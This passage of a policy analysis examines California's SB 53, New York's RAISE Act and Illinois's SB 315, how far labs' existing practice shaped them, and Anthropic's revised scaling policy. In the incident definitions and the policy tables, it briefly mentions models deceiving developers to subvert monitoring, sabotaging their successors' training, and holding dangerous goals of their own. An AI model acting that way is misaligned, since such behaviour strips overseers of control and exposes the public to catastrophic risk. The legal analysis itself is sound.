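- a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

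The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be reportable. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature limited some categories to incidents that cause harm as one of the changes it made to answer the bill's opponents. Deception by a model is reportable even if nobody is injured, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Labs find much of the deceptive behavior they describe in system cards through such tests.

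A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may recognize equivalent federal standards only for incident reporting, so a developer could not use one to avoid publishing a framework.

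The whistleblower provisions fill the gap in the law that the California Report identified. A large developer now breaks the law when it violates its framework, so an employee who reports such a violation is reporting illegal conduct. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The chapter does not protect disclosures to journalists, and the legislature removed contractors from it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update anyone who reports a concern every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

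A law against retaliation requires much more of a company than publishing a whistleblowing policy. An employee who sues first has to show that their whistleblowing probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules do not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

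Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the act, disagreed about the effects of this ban. One argued that it gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that companies can't stay silent, because the act makes them publish their frameworks and risk assessments. The first commenter answered that nothing makes them discuss the subject in podcasts and blog posts, where saying nothing is still the safest choice. The first commenter seems right, but the good-faith exception should make the effect small for a company that says what it believes and has reasonable grounds for it.

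### What changes when the conduct stays the same

SB 53 requires little new writing from a company that has already published a framework and system cards, but it changes the consequences of falling short. Anthropic once missed an evaluation deadline under its voluntary policy by three days. If a large developer missed a deadline in its SB 53 framework by the same margin, that could be a violation. The good-faith exception would not help, because it covers only statements. The attorney general might well ignore such a small lapse, and any fine would have to reflect its severity.

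It is unknown how strictly a court would read a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. It is easy to tell whether a company has kept a promise to test every three months, but much harder to tell whether it has kept one to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it makes a new model available to third parties for use, so publishing nothing is now also a violation. The act has no exception for previews like Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It does exempt access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might try to argue that a preview qualifies.

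The act also applies to companies that never volunteered. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) gives xAI as an example. Covering these companies is probably the act's largest practical effect, since the most careful labs were already doing most of the publishing. However, the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Those with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish the short report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but they face no civil penalties under the act if they don't.

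The document a law makes enforceable may differ from the one that inspired the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and could go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

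A company can therefore make cautious promises in its legal framework and more ambitious ones in its voluntary policy. If it breaks the ambitious ones, it may not have broken the law unless it lies about having kept them. The attorney general might argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, because the act defines the term broadly as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But a company that has clearly labeled one document as its compliance framework would have a good counterargument.

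### What the company still decides

SB 53 requires a company to define thresholds but lets it choose their level, its safeguards, and how much risk is acceptable once those safeguards are in place. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a framework could apparently state that the company does not use outside evaluators.

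The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies' frameworks differ in how often they test, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and whether their commitments include deleting a model's weights or only pausing development. SB 53 makes each company keep its own promises, so the company that promised most has the strictest obligations, which gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording.

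SB 53's requirements are process duties, meaning that a company must plan, document, disclose and follow its own procedure. Under a limit on risk, the law itself sets a level of danger that the company may not exceed. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators first passed it, included such a limit by banning the release of unreasonably risky models. Under process duties alone, a company can lawfully release a very dangerous model if its plan allows it, whereas a limit on risk can prohibit the release even if the company followed every step of its plan.

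Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) judged the act, SB 53, against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It called SB 53 "a foundational but limited regulatory regime". Much of that result follows from the act's design, since it sets no safety standard and was therefore unlikely to score well for safety.

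### Management-based regulation

Governments regulated in this way long before frontier AI. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer distinguished three kinds of rules by the stage of a company's work each targets. Technology-based rules specify the equipment or methods a company must use. Performance-based rules specify the results it must achieve or avoid, such as a maximum level of pollution. Management-based rules require it to plan how it will achieve a public goal, and sometimes to carry out the plan. In a 2001 working paper, Coglianese and Lazer wrote that this approach shifts "the locus of policy discretion" from the regulator to the company.

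"Management-Based Regulation: Prescribing Private Management to Achieve Public Goals" (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that management-based rules make most sense when regulators can't easily measure results and companies' operations are too varied, or change too quickly, for one prescribed method. Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well. Its few developers use broadly similar methods, but the technology changes every few months, and a government can't easily measure how much a model has raised the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

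American food safety rules are a good comparison. Since the 1990s, meat and poultry processors have had to identify hazards at every stage of production, find the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point and say what they will do if they exceed it. Like an AI developer under SB 53, a processor sets its own limits and doesn't need the government to approve its plan first. But federal inspectors can read the plan and all the records behind it, take samples and make their own measurements. The Department of Agriculture also added performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. SB 53 has no equivalent to the inspections or the performance standards.

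A weaker example is the Massachusetts toxic chemicals law, which required companies to plan how to reduce their use of toxic substances. The plans remained confidential, and companies did not have to carry them out. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Planning can apparently change behavior when companies find measures that also save them money. SB 53 goes further than the Massachusetts law by making frameworks public and requiring companies to comply with them.

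Coglianese and Lazer used a simple model to show when a duty to plan is enough. Let C be the cost of planning and M the net benefit to the company of carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. P1 is the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 is the expected penalty for planning but not carrying out the plan. After planning, the company carries out the plan if M exceeds −P2, meaning that any net cost of doing so is less than P2. Before planning, it compares the result it expects from planning, minus C, with −P1.

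If a company would benefit from carrying out its plan, the government only needs to make it plan. Otherwise, the government must also enforce the plan. Coglianese and Lazer thought that companies most often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to carry out the plan. SB 53 is written as if this were the case, since it requires companies to do both.

Enforcing plans can also discourage honest planning. In one example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard the government would force it to spend $2 million fixing, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company would rather not plan. An AI developer may have a similar reason not to run a test that could trigger a promise that is expensive to keep, or not to make the promise at all.

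Coglianese and Lazer concluded that if a regulator can't evaluate companies' planning, the companies will probably write plans that minimize their own costs. They suggested three ways to make planning more transparent: punishing false data, protecting whistleblowers and measuring some of the data independently. SB 53 punishes false statements and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't give the state a way to measure anything itself. Even a right to inspect might not be enough. Coglianese and Lazer cited a 2002 federal report that found that food inspectors were present in every plant but typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' safety plans.

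### A hypothetical example

Halden is an invented developer with annual revenue just over $500 million. In January it publishes a framework with a threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if people with basic biology training do much better at planning to make a dangerous pathogen with the model's help than without it. Halden promises to release such a model only with a filter that blocks at least 95% of test requests for help with biological weapons.

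SB 53 requires Halden to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, but not to adopt this threshold, use a filter or commit to the 95% figure. Halden could have chosen 80%, or promised only "appropriate" safeguards. The attorney general could argue that such a vague framework did not comply with the act, but a court would have few standards to judge it by.

In June Halden's new model crosses the threshold. This is not a critical safety incident, so Halden doesn't have to file an incident report and may release the model if the filter works as promised. By the day of release it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessment, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the steps it took under its framework. If Halden releases the model without the filter, it has violated its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If it also tells the public that the filter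 is running, it has probably made a materially false statement. But if the filter blocks 95% of the test requests, Halden has not violated SB 53, even if outside experts still consider the model too dangerous.

In September customers complain that the filter blocks legitimate vaccine research, and Halden decides to lower the figure to 70%. It must change its framework before its engineers loosen the filter, because loosening it while the framework still commits Halden to 95% would be a violation. It must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, so citing customer demand would apparently be enough.

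It is less clear whether Halden can rely on the new wording before publishing it. The act requires a company to comply with its published framework, but also gives it a month to publish changes. If Halden kept advertising the 95% figure during that month, it would risk making a false statement. It must publish a new model report only if it has "substantially modified" the model, and its own framework describes how it decides that.

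Suppose an employee responsible for biological risk thinks the weaker filter creates a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The employee can tell the attorney general, and Halden is not allowed to retaliate. But if Halden changed its framework properly and told the truth, the attorney general has no violation to penalize under SB 53, even if the employee is right about the danger. If someone then used the model to cause mass casualties, Halden would have to report the incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Halden could face a penalty under SB 53 for failing to report, but not for the casualties. Victims could still try to sue under other laws, because SB 53 leaves rights and remedies under those laws in place.

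### What a violation costs

The maximum penalty is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, the lowest revenue that makes a company a large frontier developer, and 0.01% for a company earning $10 billion. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, what matters is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If Halden thought it had a one in four chance of paying the $1 million maximum for breaking its promise about the filter, its expected penalty would be $250,000. Delaying a release by a month to keep the promise could easily cost more. The maximum applies to each violation, so the total could be much higher. But the act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a faulty filter that runs for 60 days might be one violation or 60.

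The penalty alone is therefore unlikely to make a large company do anything expensive. Publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general and the possibility that an employee will report a violation probably matter more. A company that relies on a reputation for safety has more to lose from either.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), but most of the text she signed will never take effect. She and legislators had agreed to replace it with something closer to SB 53 (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

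| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Where incident reports go | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
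| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to both the amended act and the state's published code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Secondary sources disagree about the date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for example, gives July 1, 2027.

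New York's amended act has the same ten framework subjects as California's SB 53, the same yearly review and 30-day justification, and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It also lets a system card serve as the model report. New York requires a framework that "describes in detail" how a company "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. This could give New York's attorney general a better case against a vague framework, but the company still sets its own thresholds. The act has no whistleblower protections.

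New York's 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer can't delay the deadline by investigating until it is certain. But because New York adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, it will get faster reports about the same few events. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the new office has discretion to pass these reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general.

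In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, emphasized the office, along with faster reporting and higher penalties for repeat violations. Large developers will fund the office through fees. They must also file a statement with it identifying their owners and contacts, renew the statement every two years, and pay $1,000 for each day they fail to file. The office can make rules, including rules that require more reporting or publication, whereas California's legislature gave its Office of Emergency Services no such general power. New York can therefore require developers to disclose more without passing another law, though the amended act doesn't expressly let the office set a maximum level of risk.

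## Did existing practice limit what the bills could demand?

A sponsor who defends a bill by pointing out that labs already do what it requires can't use that defense for a clause that goes further. Opponents can accept the rest of the bill and attack that clause alone. They can also argue that if a leading lab's conduct shows that a duty is workable, a duty no lab has taken on may not be. A sponsor who needs a few more votes, or a governor's signature, will probably give up that clause first. The remaining bill requires little that the leading labs weren't already doing, and legislators in the next state start from there. This effect is called anchoring, because existing company practice becomes the reference point that limits what a law can demand.

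Anchoring is hard to tell apart from ordinary lobbying. Companies object most to duties that would make them do something new, so under either explanation legislators would mostly cut duties that no lab had taken on. The most useful evidence comes from amendments where legislators cut something labs already did or kept something labs didn't do.

### What California cut from SB 53

*SB 53* (2025), a September 11 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The table compares seven of them with labs' practices in mid-2025.

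| Change to SB 53 | Did any lab already do what the earlier text required? |
|---|---|
| Dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030 | No. None of the seven companies in the *AI Safety Index* had hired an independent expert to check its internal safety evaluations |
| Replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries for the state | The closest practice was Anthropic's promise to notify the US government about more dangerous models |
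| Limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm | No. No lab had a public process for reporting incidents to a government |
| Removed contractors from whistleblower protection | Unclear. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy |
| Raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million | Not applicable |
| Cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million | Not applicable |
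| Replaced the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Not applicable |

Labs' own practices don't include fines or determine whom a law covers, so anchoring the bills to those practices can't explain the lower penalty, the higher revenue threshold or the attorney general's loss of power. Cost and bargaining explain those changes better.

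The audit requirement is the best evidence that existing practice limited what California's bill could demand. According to CSIS, legislators added it in July 2025, the month after the California Report supported third-party evaluation, and removed it before passing the bill. The committee noted that the requirement matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and companies would have had more than four years to prepare, but Wiener couldn't say that labs already did such audits.

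Legislators kept other new duties, some over industry objections. In their joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called it unnecessary to send the state summaries of internal risk every three months. They also objected to whistleblower rules for a single industry and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Legislators kept the summaries and the whistleblower rules and did not grant the 60 days. They also kept incident reporting, for which no lab offered a precedent.

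If the anchoring objection is right, duties like these should be the first to be cut. In SB 53, a lack of precedent usually narrowed a duty, and among the major new duties only the audit disappeared completely. The audit may have been dropped because an auditor would check the company's judgment of its own safety work, whereas an incident report or a whistleblower channel leaves that judgment to the company.

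### What New York cut from the RAISE Act

Alex Bores left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047 before he introduced the RAISE Act. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article about an early draft, reported that Bores had left out a new state board and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047," Bores said. Lists of amendments don't include omissions like these, so they understate how far opponents had already narrowed such bills. The fight over SB 1047 probably influenced these omissions more than labs' practices did, since Bores kept the outside audit, which labs weren't doing either.

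The New York State Senate's text of the bill as introduced required a yearly third-party audit, with the auditor given access to unredacted documents. The auditor would report any violations, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report. The table shows this and four other provisions across later versions.

| | Introduced March 27, 2025 | June 3 version | June 9 version, which passed | Amended law, March 2026 |
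|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Senior staff named as responsible for compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

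The audit was still in the New York State Senate's June 3 text. Open States, which tracks legislation, dates the next version to June 9 and the votes to June 12. The version that legislators passed no longer contained the audit, although some later accounts, including Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), date its removal to the negotiations with Governor Hochul.

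New York's legislators weren't copying California's final law when they dropped their audit requirement, because California did not enact SB 53 until September, and the bill had no audit requirement of its own until July. The texts don't show whether the legislators gave in to opposition, which CSIS describes as fierce, or found it hard to defend a duty that no lab had taken on.

Anchoring explains less well why New York's legislators removed the whistleblower section. They removed the audit requirement the same week, but California's legislators kept their whistleblower section three months later, when the labs' public practices were much the same.

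The maximum penalties also changed twice. Under the original formula, a developer that had spent $200 million on training compute would have faced a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Legislators then fixed the maximums at those amounts, which raised them for developers that had spent less and lowered them for those that had spent more. The amended law later cut both maximums by 90%.

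Hochul made the largest cuts. In December 2025 she crossed out the bill and replaced it with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). AI companies had been urging her to bring the bill closer to California's law, and Leading the Future began running ads against Bores the same week.

Her version removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. The New York State Senate's text of the bill as passed would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled in certain ways, such as through a biological weapon.

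Labs had already promised something similar. At Seoul they had pledged not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own thresholds, and most published frameworks stated conditions for halting development. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organizations because of the model's ability to find security vulnerabilities. CSIS considers that decision consistent with the Seoul pledge but notes that no authority could have forced Anthropic to make it.

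The ban differed from the promise in who would judge the risk. At Seoul the companies kept that decision for themselves, while under the RAISE Act as passed, the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release or impose a penalty. A defender of the anchoring objection could fairly argue that the labs' real practice was to judge their own models, and that the law could not go beyond this. But companies would probably resist losing control over releases whatever their practice was, so lobbying explains the cut at least as well.

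Hochul's version also dropped the duty to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Anthropic's framework already documented a similar role, but most companies' frameworks did not. This suggests that a safety-focused lab's practice does little to help a sponsor keep a requirement in a bill if most labs don't follow it.

### California's law as a template

CSIS compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. It recorded what each text required, whom it covered and which harms it counted as catastrophic. All nine included four measures: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them.

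CSIS's main finding was that bills mirroring industry practice became law while more demanding ones stalled. This fits the anchoring objection but is weak evidence for it. Of the six state bills, three had become law or were awaiting signature by a governor who had said he would sign, Newsom had vetoed one, and two were still pending. CSIS also did not examine why legislators voted for the bills, only what the bills required.

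Its own comparison contains some evidence against strict anchoring. Every text except Anthropic's proposal required security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. Labs did protect their weights, but legislators evidently did not treat Anthropic's proposed list as the most they could ask for.

CSIS mainly attributes the similarities to "coevolution", meaning that the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in several of these efforts at once. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the EU code and the California Report. People who carry their ideas from one text to the next would produce similar laws even if company practice had no influence.

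CSIS also suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have created a "lock-in effect". After California set a benchmark, the RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill quickly moved toward it. On this account, California's law limited the later bills, and company practice mattered only because it had shaped that law.

The last stage of the RAISE Act fits this well. The 2026 amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed the whole article that legislators had passed and replaced it with a new one. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes praise for the agreement for building on California's framework and creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

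But lock-in can't explain why New York's legislators dropped the audit in June 2025, before there was a California law to copy. New York's final law also still goes beyond SB 53, with a shorter reporting deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations and an office that can make rules. California's law seems to have led New York to weaken the RAISE Act after legislators passed it, but not all the way to the level of SB 53.

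The gap between the two state laws also shows what supporters of the RAISE Act lost by arguing from existing practice. TheZvi wrote that most of the affected labs already published their safety plans and would only have to add the tests they intended to run. This was a good argument for the publication duty, but it didn't support the ban on dangerous releases. TheZvi defended the ban directly, arguing that a company shouldn't release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Sponsors can always make this kind of argument, whatever labs do. In New York it persuaded legislators, or at least did not put them off, but it did not persuade the governor.

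### Why Illinois kept the audit

Illinois is the clearest counterexample to both anchoring and lock-in. In February 2025, state representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* in the Illinois General Assembly. It would have required a third-party audit at least once a year and a published risk assessment at least every 90 days, but it did not become law. SB 315, which Didech sponsored in the House and Mary Edly-Allen in the Senate, added an audit requirement to the template that California and New York had adopted. It was enacted as *Public Act 104-0538*, which defines a safety framework in the same words as SB 53.

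The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it has stronger internal reporting duties for whistleblower complaints than the other two states' laws.

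OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic said it was the first lab to support it. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that had also sponsored SB 53, helped shape the bill. Opponents included TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz. So not every large developer was in favor, even if some objected only through their trade groups.

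*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, raised two objections to the audit at committee hearings. One was that audits would be expensive for startups. This objection was weak because the audit applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, though Kudon predicted that more companies would reach that figure as the industry grew.

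His other objection was that the audit "violates the principle that we set out at the very beginning", which was that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. An industry representative was openly using the California and New York laws as a ceiling. Lock-in would look like this in practice, but the argument failed in Illinois.

Didech told Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, that House lawyers and a working group of legislators had looked into whether anyone could carry out the audit the bill required. They found small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could, so "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill". Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, told WIRED that labs might hire one of the Big Four accounting firms or a research organization such as METR.

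Didech argued that auditors were available, not that labs already had such audits. This is a different kind of evidence that a duty is workable, and sponsors can use it for other duties that no lab has taken on, as long as someone has the skills to carry them out. It isn't conclusive, because having enough accountants doesn't mean there are standards for them to apply. Ninia Linero of TechNet had already objected in committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

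Legislators also made the audit easier to accept. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbor from acting as an auditor. Legislators then specified who could conduct the audit and what it had to cover, added rules to protect confidential information, and delayed the requirement until 2028. They made some of these changes at Anthropic's request.

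The NYU Stern center points to the labs' support, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of the fierce technology lobby Illinois faced. Anthropic's support can't be the whole explanation, because it had also backed SB 53, and California's legislators still dropped the audit from that bill. OpenAI's support was new. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that the three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel" by passing aligned laws. OpenAI apparently wanted Illinois to follow the template more than it objected to one addition.

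Timing probably helped as well. Anthropic announced the restrictions on Mythos only weeks before the votes, and Didech cited the model as evidence that the dangers were real. One state is too small a sample to show whether the auditors, the labs, the amendments or the political mood mattered most.

As Wisor told Dougherty, the audit only checks whether a company is following its own framework, and a company could follow every step and still release something risky. The audit gives the public a reason to believe what labs report about their compliance, but the auditor cannot decide that a framework is too weak. This limit probably made the audit easier for the labs to accept than New York's ban, which would have let the state make that kind of judgment.

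The Illinois law puts duties on the auditors too, with possible penalties, and CSIS fears this could discourage the small research groups that now evaluate models. The audits would then go mainly to large accounting firms, which have far more experience checking compliance than testing AI models.

### Does a weak first law lead to a stronger one?

Supporters of modest bills answer the anchoring objection by arguing that a weak first law makes a stronger second one easier to pass. An auditor can't check compliance with a framework that a company hasn't written, so a law that requires frameworks prepares the way for one that requires audits. And once companies have to meet California's requirements, complying with a similar law in Illinois requires little beyond what Illinois has added. On this view, existing practice can become more demanding as companies adopt what each new law requires.

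The order in which the states acted somewhat supports this argument. Within about nine months of Newsom signing SB 53, New York went further than California on oversight and reporting, and Illinois then added the audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* had noted that neither of the first two laws required audits and predicted that advocates would try to add them. They succeeded in Illinois, the next state to legislate, where Didech's earlier bill had failed without the template.

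New York's history counts against it. Large majorities in its legislature passed a bill stronger than SB 53, and Hochul used SB 53 to replace it. Without a weaker law in California, she would have had no ready-made substitute to offer. She might then have signed something closer to the original, and New York would have had a ban on dangerous releases. Or she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York would not have had the law it has now.

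Since SB 53, New York and Illinois have added only measures that make it easier to find out what companies are doing and to check whether they keep their own promises. None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be, and all of them cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. The sequence therefore supports the incrementalist reply for reporting and verification, but so far no weak law in it has led to a limit on risk.

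Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked whether these laws would be "a springboard toward stronger, more mature forms of AI governance" or would let modest standards get "locked in as the long-term norm". He considered SB 315 a positive development but a low baseline. Wisor said the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge whether a model was ready for release. That step would restore much of what New York's legislators had voted for in June 2025.

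The incrementalist reply also depends on states remaining free to pass the next law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, the draft would make the state laws' core duties national and bar states from regulating AI development for three years.

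## What happens when a lab changes the practice the law was built on?

Sponsors based the state laws on labs' practices in 2025, but the labs have kept changing those practices. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalize. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change.

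### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version built on the original design. It contains "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic has measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Each level of capability required a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. The policy left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

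Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
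| Helping expert teams make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and warn policymakers about likely threats | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security that could stop most state-backed thieves |
| Sabotage by models with extensive access, for example to the training of their successors | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
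| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical development work, and test models' behavior systematically | Make a strong argument that no user, thief or insider could use the model for a catastrophe, and that it has no dangerous goals of its own |

The two columns are close in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ most in the last row, where the danger is greatest and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee safety alone.

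Anthropic now promises to pause only under certain conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay a model if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it can't match their safety. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. The first two conditions depend on what rivals are doing in private, which Anthropic concedes it often won't know. Neither condition applies in a close race that includes at least one careless company.

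Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors didn't keep up. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also added two kinds of publication. One is a Risk Report, which it promised to publish every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve any report whose case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway.

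The other addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists dated goals for security, safeguards, policy and making models behave as intended. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress on these goals but that they are not hard commitments. It wrote that this strategy "borrows from the transparency approach we've been championing for frontier AI legislation". After legislators took the idea of a safety framework from Anthropic, the company was now modeling its framework on the kind of law it had lobbied for. A sponsor who bases the next bill on Anthropic's practice will therefore partly be reusing the ideas behind the last one.

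### Why it stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The risk to the public depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had supported SB 53 on similar grounds.

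Anthropic also gave practical reasons for the change. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described the report's top level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

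Other companies share the worry about competition. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

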